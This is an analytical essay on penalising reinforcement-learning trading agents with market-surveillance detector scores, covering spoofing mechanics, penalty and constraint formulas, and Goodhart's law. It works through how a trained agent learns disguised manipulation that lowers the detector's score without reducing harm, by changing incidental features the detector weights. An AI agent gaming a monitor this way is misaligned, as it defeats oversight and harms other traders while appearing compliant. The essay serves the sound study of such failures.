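# Training trading agents against machine-learned market surveillance

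## Order books, spoofing, surveillance detectors and trained trading agents

A trading agent is a computer program that decides when to place, change and cancel orders on a financial market. Many trading agents now learn their strategy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out many actions and comes to favor those that earn the most reward. If the only reward is trading profit, the most profitable strategy may be illegal, because deceiving other traders can be lucrative. To prevent this, a developer can use a surveillance detector, the kind of program that brokers and exchanges use to spot manipulation, and subtract its suspicion score from the agent's reward. The agent may then stop manipulating, or it may settle on a form of manipulation that the detector does not recognize, and the developer cannot tell which has happened from the score alone.

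### The order book and how spoofing works

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. If nobody on the other side meets that price, the order rests in the book until somebody does or the owner cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best resting orders. The small book below is from *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), with one large buy order removed.

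| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.12 | 4 |
| Sell | 101.10 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 |

The best offer is 101.03 and the best bid is 101.01. The gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint, 101.02, usually serves as "the price". A market order to buy ten shares takes eight at 101.03 and two at 101.04, leaving 101.04 as the best offer.

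Traders routinely cancel limit orders. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, counted orders in Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023. When the buy and sell sides of the book were balanced, about 7.0 new limit orders to buy arrived each second, along with 6.0 cancellations of such orders and fewer than 0.2 market orders to buy.

Traders watch the book because its tilt carries information. A common measure is the volume imbalance,

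$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a},$$

where $V^b$ is the quantity waiting to buy and $V^a$ the quantity waiting to sell. García Arenas takes both at the best prices only and calls the book buy-heavy when ω exceeds one third. In Apple shares, market orders to buy arrived almost nine times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one. A sell order at the best offer had a 19% chance of trading within a second in the buy-heavy book, against 10% in the sell-heavy one. Anyone with shares to sell would therefore like the book to look buy-heavy.

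A spoofer fakes that appearance. The table leaves out the spoofer's order, a bid for 200 shares priced below the best bid so that it is unlikely to trade. Including it raises the quantity waiting to buy from 32 shares to 232, against 47 for sale, and moves the imbalance over all the levels shown from −0.19 to +0.66. Traders who believe the bid is genuine expect the price to rise, so they buy or raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the bid for 200 shares.

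The Nasdaq figures are correlations, and a tilt that reflects real demand might draw a stronger response than a fake one. Wang and colleagues tested fake tilts in a simulated market. Some of their traders ignored the book, and others used it to predict which prices would lead to a trade. The traders who used the book made prices more accurate and trading more beneficial overall, but a spoofer could mislead them, and simple spoofing moved prices in the direction the spoofer wanted. When the traders could change strategy in response, fewer relied on the book, but enough still did to leave the market vulnerable to spoofing.

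In the best-known real case, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015. He allegedly used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders betting that prices would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

Spoofing is hard to detect because market making, an honest and useful business, leaves similar traces. A market maker continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread when both sides trade. Whenever the price moves, the quotes go out of date and the market maker cancels and replaces them. Its record, like a spoofer's, contains many short-lived orders, some of them large, and trades on one side while orders on the other go unfilled. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) note in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* that American commodities law distinguishes the two by the intent to cancel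 before execution, but order data doesn't record intent. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) add that the many updates in a modern order book hide the few that matter.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

A detector takes a trader's order stream, the time-ordered list of the trader's order submissions, changes and cancellations, and returns a score, usually between 0 for trading that looks legitimate and 1 for trading that looks manipulative. Most detectors first reduce the list to features, such as the size of the orders relative to the rest of the book, their distance from the best price, how soon they leave the book, and whether the trader traded on the opposite side in the meantime.

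The simplest detectors use hand-written rules that specify which combinations of features trigger an alert. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026), a simulator for testing controls on trading agents, uses several such rules. One raises an alert when a trader places a large order near the best price, trades on the other side while that order rests, and then cancels it almost entirely unfilled. A learned detector instead derives its decision rule from examples labelled legitimate or manipulative, but real markets supply few such examples.

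Some learned models in this field forecast the market rather than score the trader. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) fed a neural network the sizes and positions of new orders on cryptocurrency exchanges, and it output probabilities for the next price movement. Someone still has to turn that forecast into a judgement about a person's orders.

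A detector raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to catch more manipulation but also produce more false alerts. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 trading sessions are manipulative. With a low threshold, the detector might raise 78 alerts, 18 of them correct. Its recall, the share of manipulative sessions that it catches, is then 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 18 out of 78, or 23%. Compliance staff have to review all 60 false alerts. With a higher threshold, the detector might raise 18 alerts, 12 of them correct, which raises precision to 67% but lowers recall to 60%.

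Because manipulation is rare, even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones. A learned detector that Nandi and colleagues tested caught all 2,400 test episodes of the strategies that their search program had found, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. At those rates, if a surveillance desk screened 10,000 sessions, 100 of them manipulative and the rest by market makers like that one, it would get 100 correct alerts and 1,485 false ones, a precision of about 6%.

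A developer who uses the score itself in training doesn't need a threshold. The agent is then penalized for mildly suspicious behavior even when it wouldn't trigger an alert, and an agent doing legitimate market making incurs that penalty every day.

### Who runs the surveillance

Trading firms, exchanges and regulators all run detectors, on different data. *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2020), a chapter of the European rules on algorithmic trading that Britain carried over into its own law, requires an investment firm to monitor all trading that passes through its systems, including its clients' trading, and to keep an automated system that generates alerts. The preamble to those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), distinguishes this surveillance, whose alerts arrive the following day, from controls that act before an order leaves the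 firm. Nandi and colleagues call a control of the second kind a gate. Unlike a detector, a gate can stop an order from reaching the market.

An exchange sees all its members' orders, but only in its own book. European law requires it to detect and report suspected abuse, according to an explanatory memorandum of the European Commission. It should also be able to replay the order book of a past session, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016).

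Regulators have the widest view of trading. In 2016 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, began to combine trading data across firms and markets. It sent each firm a monthly report card on possible spoofing and on layering, a variant with orders at several prices. FINRA's *Potential Manipulation Report* lists the exceptions that a firm's orders generated during the review period, but the firm doesn't get the detector. FINRA suspended the cards starting with the July 2021 review period, according to its *Cross-Market Supervision Report Cards*.

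The firm's own detector is the realistic one to train against. Training requires a score for each of hundreds or thousands of practice runs, and the firm holds the detector's code and can run it on simulated orders as often as it likes. An outside body comments only on orders the firm has actually sent, and does so late. A developer could build an imitation of an exchange's detector, but the agent would then adapt to the imitation.

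Once an agent has been trained to lower the score from the firm's detector, a low score from that detector is no longer independent evidence of good conduct. The firm needs a held-out detector, one not used in training, to check the finished agent.

### Training in a simulated market

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes something about the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one complete run, such as a trading day. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, using only the rewards and no labels for which actions were good.

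*ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, an investor agent that starts the simulated day with cash. Once a minute, it observes its holdings, the spread, the imbalance of the order book and the latest price changes, and it can buy a fixed number of shares, sell that number or do nothing. Its reward at each step is the change in the value of its cash and shares.

Whether an agent could learn to spoof depends partly on the actions it is permitted. This investor sends only market orders, which never rest in the book, so it could not learn to spoof however it was trained. Spoofing becomes possible when an agent can place and cancel limit orders, and most useful trading agents need to do both.

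Penalties are nothing exotic here. In a second example from Amrouni and colleagues the agent has to buy 20,000 shares within four hours, and the developer deducts a fixed amount for every share still missing at the end. The surveillance proposal adds one more deduction:

$$R = P - \lambda D.$$

Here $P$ is the profit of an episode, $D$ is the detector's score for it, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of score. An important difference between the two deductions is that the first measures exactly what the developer cares about, missing shares, while the second measures a detector's assessment of the agent's orders.

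Developers train trading agents in simulation because practice on a real exchange is expensive, and it is unlawful if the agent may try manipulation. Much of the research uses ABIDES, a freely available simulator introduced in *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019). It runs tens of thousands of trading programs against a simulated exchange whose messages follow Nasdaq's formats. The exchange matches each order at the best available price, taking the oldest order first when prices are equal, and handles partial trades and cancellations.

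The simulator is useful for studying manipulation for two reasons. An experimenter can rerun the same day with a single change, such as removing one trader's orders, to measure how those orders affected the price. The logs also identify every trader, so the experimenter knows who was manipulating.

ABIDES-Gym's weakness is that only one agent can learn. The other traders follow programs that training does not change. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) extended it to several agents that learn together. In that market, strategies trained against a fixed price response did badly once the market makers adapted. The paper studied the execution of large orders, not spoofing, but spoofing may also be less profitable against traders who can learn to distrust it.

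### Agents that learned to manipulate for profit

The case for a penalty rests on models in which agents that faced no penalty came to manipulate the market. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who tries to enlarge a portfolio and can choose between honest moves and ready-made spoofing moves. When both cost the same, spoofing is among the best choices in most situations. With a large enough fine for spoofing, only honest moves remain optimal.

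In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas went further by not including spoofing as an explicit action. Their market maker can place only ordinary small and large orders, earns the spread and is penalized for holding a large inventory. They proved that, for some level of tolerance to inventory risk, it will learn to spoof if buy orders trade more readily than sell orders when the book is sell-heavy, and sell orders trade more readily than buy orders when it is buy-heavy. The Nasdaq stocks they examined met these conditions.

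Two papers from July 2026 concern manipulation through real trades, in which a trader drives the price up and then sells. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent with no prior knowledge of how its trades moved the price. After 500 episodes it had found a profitable round trip at moderate volatility, but no method they tried could find one reliably at high volatility. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one large investor among 20,000 simulated retail traders and improved its strategy by evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning. Over 2,000 trading days, the investor completed 8 to 11 cycles of buying, pushing the price up and selling out, with an average return of 37.7%.

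All four results depend on how prices respond in the model. Zhou and colleagues say so in their title, and their self-sustaining cycles disappeared when they replaced their price response with a proportional one. In Cartea and colleagues' model, a large order always tilts the book, but they show that the result also holds as long as it does so often enough. These results don't establish how often a profit-driven agent on a real exchange would start manipulating the market, but they do show that an agent can learn to manipulate without being designed to. Byrd's experiment with a spoofing agent, discussed in its own section below, starts from the same observation.

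The success of the fine in Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' model needs to be interpreted carefully because the model assumes perfect detection. It labels the manipulative moves, so the fine always falls on those moves. A developer with a real detector can penalize only the orders its detector flags as manipulative.

### The developer and the manipulator

The honest developer of the opening paragraph and a manipulator trying to avoid detection could both use the formula $R = P - \lambda D$. The developer uses $D$ as a proxy for harm to other traders and adjusts $\lambda$ until the agent behaves. The manipulator uses $D$ to represent the chance of getting caught and $\lambda$ to represent the resulting fine. With the same simulator, detector and penalty weight, the training algorithm will find the same policies for both.

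*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a generative model that learned to spoof a simulated market while disguising its orders as market making. It also describes a trading agent that had profit as its only objective and learned to spoof without being prompted. An honest developer who adds a surveillance detector to the second setup may end up with an agent much like the first, which spoofs and disguises it.

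Evasion, meaning a fall in the detector's score while the manipulative effect on other traders remains, is the manipulator's goal but a failure for the developer. The manipulator can stop once the score is low, but the developer has to find out why it is low by measuring in the simulator how the agent's orders affect other traders' prices, and by running a detector that the agent has never trained against.

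## Theory: what an agent chooses when a detector's score lowers its reward

Profit and score vary from one episode to the next because the market does. A training algorithm looks for the policy that does best on average, so the developer's formula becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[D].$$

Here π is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows it. Two policies with the same average profit and the same average score are equally good by this formula, even if only one of them deceives other traders.

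### When one strategy overtakes another

Suppose strategy A earns more than strategy B but also gets a higher score. The agent prefers B once $P_B - \lambda D_B$ exceeds $P_A - \lambda D_A$, which happens when

$$\lambda > \frac{P_A - P_B}{D_A - D_B}.$$

The numerator is the profit the agent gives up by switching to B, and the denominator is the resulting drop in the detector's score. If A earns more and gets a lower score, A beats B at every λ, including zero.

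In the following invented example, an agent can choose among four strategies. Profit might be in thousands of dollars a day. The last four columns show the penalized reward, which is profit minus λ times score, for four values of the penalty weight λ.

| Strategy | Profit | Score | λ = 5 | λ = 12 | λ = 20 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious honest trading | 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.60 | −3 |
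| Active honest market making | 3 | 0.15 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −27 |
| Open manipulation | 10 | 0.90 | 5.50 | −0.80 | −8.00 | −170 |
| Disguised manipulation | 6 | 0.05 | 5.75 | 5.40 | 5.00 | −4 |

With no penalty, the agent manipulates openly. Disguised manipulation becomes its best choice when the penalty weight λ exceeds 4/0.85, or about 4.7, and remains so until λ reaches 5/0.03, or about 167. Above that, the agent does best by trading cautiously.

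Honest market making is never the best strategy, because disguised manipulation earns more and gets a lower suspicion score. Between the two honest strategies, cautious trading overtakes market making when λ exceeds 2/0.13, or about 15. A developer who raises λ from 5 to 20 to deter manipulation therefore makes market making, the useful honest strategy, less rewarding than cautious trading, while reducing the reward for disguised manipulation by less than one unit.

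Very large weights also magnify errors in the detector's scores. At λ = 167, a consistent error of 0.01 in a strategy's score shifts its reward by 1.67, which is more than cautious trading earns before the penalty. Unlike random errors in single scores, a consistent error doesn't average out over many episodes. If the agent can also decline to trade, for a profit and a score of zero, then doing nothing overtakes disguised manipulation at λ = 120, when cautious trading is already worth −1.4. In that version of the example, no weight makes the agent trade honestly, because a penalty large enough to stop the manipulation also stops the agent from trading.

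To the developer, the switch at 4.7 looks like success. The average score drops from 0.90 to 0.05, and profit falls from 10 to 6, as it might if the agent had given up a lucrative but illegal strategy.

Without the disguised strategy, the penalty works as intended. Market making overtakes open manipulation at λ = 7/0.75, or about 9.3, and stays ahead until cautious trading overtakes it at λ = 15. A developer who knows only these three strategies might sensibly choose λ = 12, where market making is the best of them. But at that value the disguised strategy earns a reward of 5.4 after the penalty, compared with 1.2 for market making.

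Even without the fourth strategy, λ = 12 is right only for these profits. If a busy market doubled every profit but didn't change the scores, every crossover would double too. Open manipulation would then be worth 9.2 at λ = 12, against 4.2 for market making. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a penalty coefficient in machine learning has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs one quantity against another that may have different units.

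### Multipliers, caps and thresholds

A developer could instead multiply the reward by one minus the score, as Byrd (2022) did for profitable sales in *Learning Not to Spoof*. Doing this to the whole profit of each invented strategy gives a reward of $P(1 - D)$, which is 0.98 for cautious trading, 2.55 for market making, 1.00 for open manipulation and 5.70 for disguised manipulation.

Since $P(1-D) = P - P \cdot D$, the multiplier is an additive penalty whose weight equals the strategy's own profit. It has no λ to tune, it ranks strategies the same way if a market doubles all profits, and it puts a heavier weight on more profitable strategies. Market making now comfortably beats cautious trading. But the disguised strategy loses only 0.30, and it would still beat market making unless its score rose above about 0.57. Open manipulation also slightly beats cautious trading, because a multiplier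 can't turn a profit into a loss.

These results depend partly on the strength of the penalty. Raising the multiplier to a power, $P(1-D)^k$, lets the developer adjust that strength again, but it also brings back the earlier problem. Cautious trading earns more reward than market making once $k$ passes about 8, but it doesn't earn more than disguised manipulation until $k$ reaches about 58.

The developer can instead cap the score, forbidding any strategy that scores above some level and letting the agent earn what it can with the rest. A cap of 0.10 allows the disguised strategy, which scores 0.05, but forbids the honest market maker, which scores 0.15. Raising the cap to 0.15 allows the market maker too, but the disguised strategy is still allowed and earns twice as much. Lowering the cap below 0.05 excludes the disguised strategy but leaves only cautious trading.

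An alert threshold with a fixed deduction is a softer version of the cap. Suppose the agent loses an amount F whenever its score exceeds 0.20. The honest market maker then loses nothing. If the disguised strategy didn't exist, any F above 7 would make market making the best choice, whereas the additive penalty needed a λ between 9.3 and 15. The threshold is therefore considerably better for a firm that mainly worries about the penalty ruining legitimate market making. But it doesn't deter the disguised strategy, whose score of 0.05 is too low to trigger the deduction.

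Under all of these rules, an agent is never worse off with more profit at the same score or a lower score at the same profit. Disguised manipulation has a higher profit and a lower score than honest market making, so no rule of this kind can rank market making above it. A different formula can change how the penalty falls on honest strategies and how much tuning it needs. To reverse the order of these two strategies, the developer needs a detector that scores them differently than the current one does, or information other than profit and score.

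### What a Lagrangian constraint changes

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a standard method for limiting an average. The developer specifies a limit $d$ on the average score, and the training algorithm finds the penalty weight itself by solving

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[D] - d).$$

This is the Lagrangian approach, which turns a constraint into a weighted penalty. For any fixed λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on profit minus λ times score, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The difference is in the outer problem, which adjusts λ. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy adapts quickly while λ rises slowly until the agent meets the limit. In the version that Ramirez and colleagues describe, λ can also fall when the agent is safely inside the limit.

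Their case for constraints over fixed penalties is partly practical. They trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%, and none of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The Lagrangian approach also has a setting to choose, the step size for updating the multiplier, but 15 of the same 20 values worked. In another task, which required half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, a systematic search for the right penalty took seven complete training runs.

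Another reason is that a fixed penalty can miss the best permitted solution, whatever its weight. In the trading example without the disguised strategy, suppose market making earned 2 instead of 3. As λ rose, the agent would switch directly from open manipulation to cautious trading at about λ = 10.2, and no weight would make market making the best choice. With a cap of 0.15 on each episode's score, the agent would choose market making. In Ramirez and colleagues' terms, fixed penalties reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve relating the objective to the constraint, and market making would fall below that envelope.

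So a constraint can be a better way to enforce a limit on the score. But when the disguised strategy is available again and the limit is 0.10 on the *average* score, the optimal policy manipulates in every episode, openly in one out of 17 and in disguise in the other 16. Disguised manipulation scores 0.05 below the limit, which leaves room for occasional open manipulation. The policy's average score is exactly 0.10, and its average profit is 6.24, slightly more than disguise alone would bring.

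For this solution, λ is 4.7, the weight at which open and disguised manipulation tie. A training algorithm that fixed λ there and solved the penalized problem would typically return one strategy or the other rather than the mixture. *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on making constrained training converge, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed weight is enough. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) works through a small case in which the best constrained policy randomizes, choosing one action with probability 2/3, while solving the penalized problem often yields a policy that doesn't randomize. In the trading example, simple updates could easily oscillate. Open manipulation pushes λ above 4.7, the agent switches to disguise, λ drifts back down, and the agent returns to open manipulation.

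A developer can remove the one openly manipulative episode by limiting the detector's score for every episode, but the agent then manipulates in disguise in all 17 episodes.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints when a requirement is non-negotiable, and avoiding market manipulation surely is. But they also concede that a penalty may be the more natural choice for a proxy quantity with no clear acceptable level. A detector's score is such a quantity, because the law forbids manipulation but does not specify whether a score of 0.10 is acceptable. A strict limit on the score can therefore give the developer a precise, auditable guarantee about the score without guaranteeing that the agent does not manipulate the market.

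### A fine for actual manipulation

Economists studied a similar calculation before anyone put a detector into a trading agent's reward. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Punishment deters by lowering the offense's expected utility.

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, applied this kind of reasoning to an investor who has to sell shares within a fixed time and is willing to spoof. The investor chooses when to spoof and when to sell at market, so as to maximize

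$$\mathbb{E}\left[X_T + Q_T\,(S_T - \Upsilon - \alpha Q_T) - \phi_q\int_0^T Q_u^2\,du - \phi_f\int_0^T c_u\,du\right].$$

$X_T$ is the investor's cash at the end, and the next term is what any leftover shares $Q_T$ would fetch at the final price $S_T$, after trading costs. The first integral penalizes holding a large position for long. The second is the fine. The variable $c_u$ equals one while the investor is spoofing and zero otherwise, so the investor pays at a rate of $\phi_f$ for every second of spoofing. (If the last share goes early, the clock stops there.)

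The solution is to spoof whenever the benefit per second exceeds $\phi_f$. The benefit comes from selling more shares through limit orders, which get better prices than market orders, and from the upward price drift that the fake demand causes. Spoofing has a cost besides the fine, because the spoof orders sometimes trade and leave the investor with more shares to sell.

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang fitted the model to Intel shares and simulated the sale of 30 shares over five minutes 10,000 times. Without spoofing, the sale brought in $2,999.69 on average. Unpunished spoofing added $12.13. With $\phi_f$ at 0.027, the gain before the fine was $7.07, and at 0.04 the investor stopped spoofing. That level makes sense because 0.04 dollars a second comes to at most $12 over five minutes, about what unpunished spoofing added.

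This result is less encouraging for the penalized trading agent than it looks, because the fine falls only on actual spoofing, as it does in Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' model. The fine enters the investor's objective just as $\lambda D$ enters the agent's, but an honest seller never pays it, and a spoofer can reduce it only by spoofing less.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the agent pays a fine F for any manipulative strategy, whatever its score. Open manipulation is then worth 10 − F and disguised manipulation 6 − F, so the agent gains nothing from disguise. Honest market making is the best choice whenever F is above 7.

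In an intermediate case, closer to real law enforcement, the score is the probability of an investigation, and investigators always reach the right verdict. The disguised manipulator is then fined only one time in 20 on average, and market making doesn't earn a higher expected reward than disguised manipulation until F exceeds 60. The honest market maker is investigated 15% of the time but never fined.

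| What the agent pays for | Best strategy as the charge rises |
|---|---|
| Its score | Open manipulation; disguised manipulation from 4.7; cautious trading from 167 |
| Manipulation, if investigators catch it | Open manipulation; disguised manipulation from 4.7; market making from 60 |
| All manipulation | Open manipulation; market making from 7 |

In the top two rows, the detector is equally unable to recognize the disguise, but the deterrent works much better when someone checks each suspicion before punishing it. The check protects the honest market maker, so the authority can raise the fine as far as it needs to. A developer who subtracts raw scores from the agent's reward omits this check.

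Economists have also modeled offenders who put effort into avoiding detection. In Langlais's *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2006), tougher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes. Someone who counted only arrests would wrongly conclude that crime had fallen, much as a developer who watched only the average score would misread its drop from 0.90 to 0.05.

In Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's model, the investor explicitly chooses whether to spoof, so the model can fine that choice directly. The market maker that Cartea and colleagues studied in 2023 makes no such explicit choice, so a developer would need a detector to recognize a manipulative sequence before fining the agent for it.

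In a simulator, the developer can partly avoid this problem by running the market with and without the agent's orders and penalizing the agent for the difference in prices. This comes closer to penalizing harm, and the agent can't reduce the penalty by disguising its orders. But honest trading also moves prices, so the developer would still have to decide which movements are legitimate.

### When the penalty works

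Suppose the developer wants the agent to choose an honest strategy with profit $P_h$ and score $D_h$. The penalty achieves this, as far as manipulation is concerned, if every manipulative strategy that the agent might find has a score

$$D_m > D_h + \frac{P_m - P_h}{\lambda}.$$

This is the crossover condition, rearranged to give the score above which the agent prefers honest trading to manipulation. When the alternative is honest market making and λ = 12, that score is 0.73 for a manipulative strategy that earns 10 and 0.40 for one that earns 6. The detector must therefore score lucrative manipulation high enough, but it can miss strategies that earn less than 1.2, because the agent wouldn't choose them even if they went undetected.

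Ordinary accuracy figures don't measure this. A detector that catches 99% of a collection of manipulative order streams might still fail, if the remaining 1% contains something profitable that the agent can learn. The collection reflects how people or programs manipulated before the penalty existed, whereas the agent looks for whatever pays best once the penalty is in place. (This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, and the next section explains the mechanism.)

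The penalty can thus succeed either because no profitable manipulation gets a low score or because the agent can't find one that does.

Theory alone can't settle whether profitable, low-scoring manipulation exists, because that depends on the detector and the market. There is some reason to expect it, though. Cartea and colleagues found that their market maker's manipulation served two purposes. In one, its large, misleading order is meant to go unfilled, as in textbook spoofing. In the other, the order can trade, because the tilted book makes it easier to unwind the position at a profit. Cartea and colleagues point out that the second kind falls outside the American commodities statute's test of intent to cancel. A detector that relied heavily on misleading orders going unfilled could also miss it.

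A developer might reply that a penalty may be enough for many trading agents, because they have few actions and get limited training. Byrd's agent has at most six actions, such as buying a set quantity at once or cancelling everything unfilled, and it observes the market as a handful of yes-or-no conditions. It can't choose its own order sizes or fine-tune its prices. Such an agent may be capable of crude spoofing but unable to disguise it. The disguised strategy would then not be available in the example, and λ = 12 would work. Search can also fail for agents with more freedom, as it often did in Tsaknaki and colleagues' volatile markets. Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed penalties but accept that moderate tuning often gives adequate results.

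I think the reply holds for some agents, but "few actions" is a poor test of which ones.

The market maker in García Arenas's model manipulates the market with a handful of ordinary orders, and it observes only its inventory and which of three ways the order book is leaning. A short menu of actions also allows many combinations, since choosing from six actions 20 times in a row gives about 3.7 quadrillion possible sequences. The main limit on an agent like Byrd's is that it can't vary the size and price of its orders, which a detector is likely to examine.

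The penalty can also make disguised manipulation easier to find. At λ = 12, open manipulation earns a reward of −0.8 and disguised manipulation earns 5.4. A half-disguised strategy midway between them, with a profit of 8 and a score of 0.475, would earn 2.3. An agent that starts out manipulating openly then earns more with every small step toward disguise, and reinforcement learning is good at following such a slope. An agent that starts from honest market making may have more difficulty if clumsy first attempts at manipulation raise its score before they raise its profit. An alert threshold gives less guidance than a continuous score, since the reward changes only when the agent crosses it.

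If an agent is very small, its developer could simulate every fixed policy and look for one that manipulates profitably with a low score. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible situations, and six actions in each make about 1.7 million policies. With seven conditions, as many as Byrd lists, there are up to 128 situations, and the number of policies has 100 digits, which is too many to simulate. The claim that the agent can't find such a policy then depends on its search being too weak, and the developer needs to check the claim again after adding an action or training the agent for longer.

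## Theory: why a detector's features lose their meaning under optimization

If the manipulators in a learned detector's training data tended to cancel orders quickly, or to trade in a particular way on the other side of the book, the detector scores traders partly on those habits. Training an agent against the score will remove any of these habits that contribute little to the agent's profit.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

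### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If a measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus noise, then choosing the case with the best $M$ also selects for noise that happened to improve $M$. Suppose a developer trains 50 agents from different random starting points and keeps the one with the lowest detector score. That agent is probably less manipulative than average, but detector error probably also lowered its score. If the errors vary as much between agents as real manipulativeness does, and both follow a normal distribution, the chosen agent's real manipulativeness is on average only half as far below the mean as its score is.

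That is easy to correct for, by discounting the best scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with artificial agents, treats it as the easiest variant to beat. The correction depends on the errors being well behaved, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage, while errors with a heavier power-law tail than the goal's can make measure and goal negatively correlated among the top values. For a detector that occasionally makes enormous mistakes, the agents that look most honest could then be worse than those that look moderately honest. (A score between 0 and 1 can't have such a tail, but the raw sum from which a detector computes it can.)

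In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to cases unlike those on which the measure was based. A detector fitted to people and hand-written scripts may give a learned agent's order stream a low score because nothing in its data looked similar. The relationship between the detector's features and manipulation may also change, so a detector that works in busy markets, where only large orders tilt the book, may fail in thin ones, where smaller orders can tilt it.

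Causal Goodhart is the most relevant variant here. A feature can correlate with the goal without influencing it, and changing the feature then does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models trained against a learned measure of answer quality, gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the measure may come to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The learned surveillance detector that Nandi and colleagues tested gave the most weight to how often a trader used market orders. This frequency distinguished the manipulative strategies in their study from the honest scripts, but it isn't what makes a fake order misleading.

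Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A manipulator might find out which trading records an exchange uses as examples of honest conduct and get disguised manipulation added to them. The next version of the detector would then learn to classify that manipulation as honest.

An honest developer can run into the first three variants without an opponent. Choosing among agents is enough to produce the regressional variant, and training is enough to produce the extremal and causal ones. Whether the fourth applies depends partly on how it is defined. Manheim and Garrabrant include in it what they call cobra effects, after the story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their formula, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. If the old goal is profit and the measure is $-\lambda D$, the new goal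 is exactly the developer's reward, so by their definition the fourth variant can arise for an honest developer too.

The agent can lower the detector's score only by changing its orders in the simulator, whereas a human opponent can also tamper with the detector's training examples or wait for a favorable update. An honest developer therefore has to worry much more about the agent disguising its orders than about sabotage of the detector.

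### Incidental and causal features

Some features of an order stream are causal, meaning that they produce the manipulation's effect on other traders. In spoofing, the obvious example is how far the trader's resting orders tilt the visible book, since other traders respond to the tilt. Incidental features merely accompanied manipulation in the training data, perhaps because several manipulators used the same software. An agent can usually change an incidental feature with little effect on its gains from manipulation, but reducing a causal one means giving up some of those gains.

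Suppose a detector computes the raw score

$$s = 2x_1 + x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is incidental and $x_2$ is causal. Changing $x_1$ by one unit costs the agent 1 in profit. Changing $x_2$ by one unit costs 4, because that is what a unit of tilt earns. Open manipulation has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, for a score of 4, and the simplest honest trading scores 0.

To lower the score by 2, the agent could reduce $x_1$ by one unit at a cost of 1, or $x_2$ by two units at a cost of 8. It therefore changes only $x_1$. The score falls by half, but the effect on other traders doesn't change.

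Removing one point of score lowers the agent's reward, before the penalty, by 0.5 through $x_1$ and by 4 through $x_2$. The agent therefore disguises its manipulation once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.5, but doesn't stop manipulating until λ exceeds 4. Between those values, the whole improvement in the score is evasion. The detector makes this worse by giving more weight to $x_1$, the feature the agent can change with less loss of reward. That weight may have been sensible for the original data, if $x_1$ separated the two groups more cleanly than $x_2$ did.

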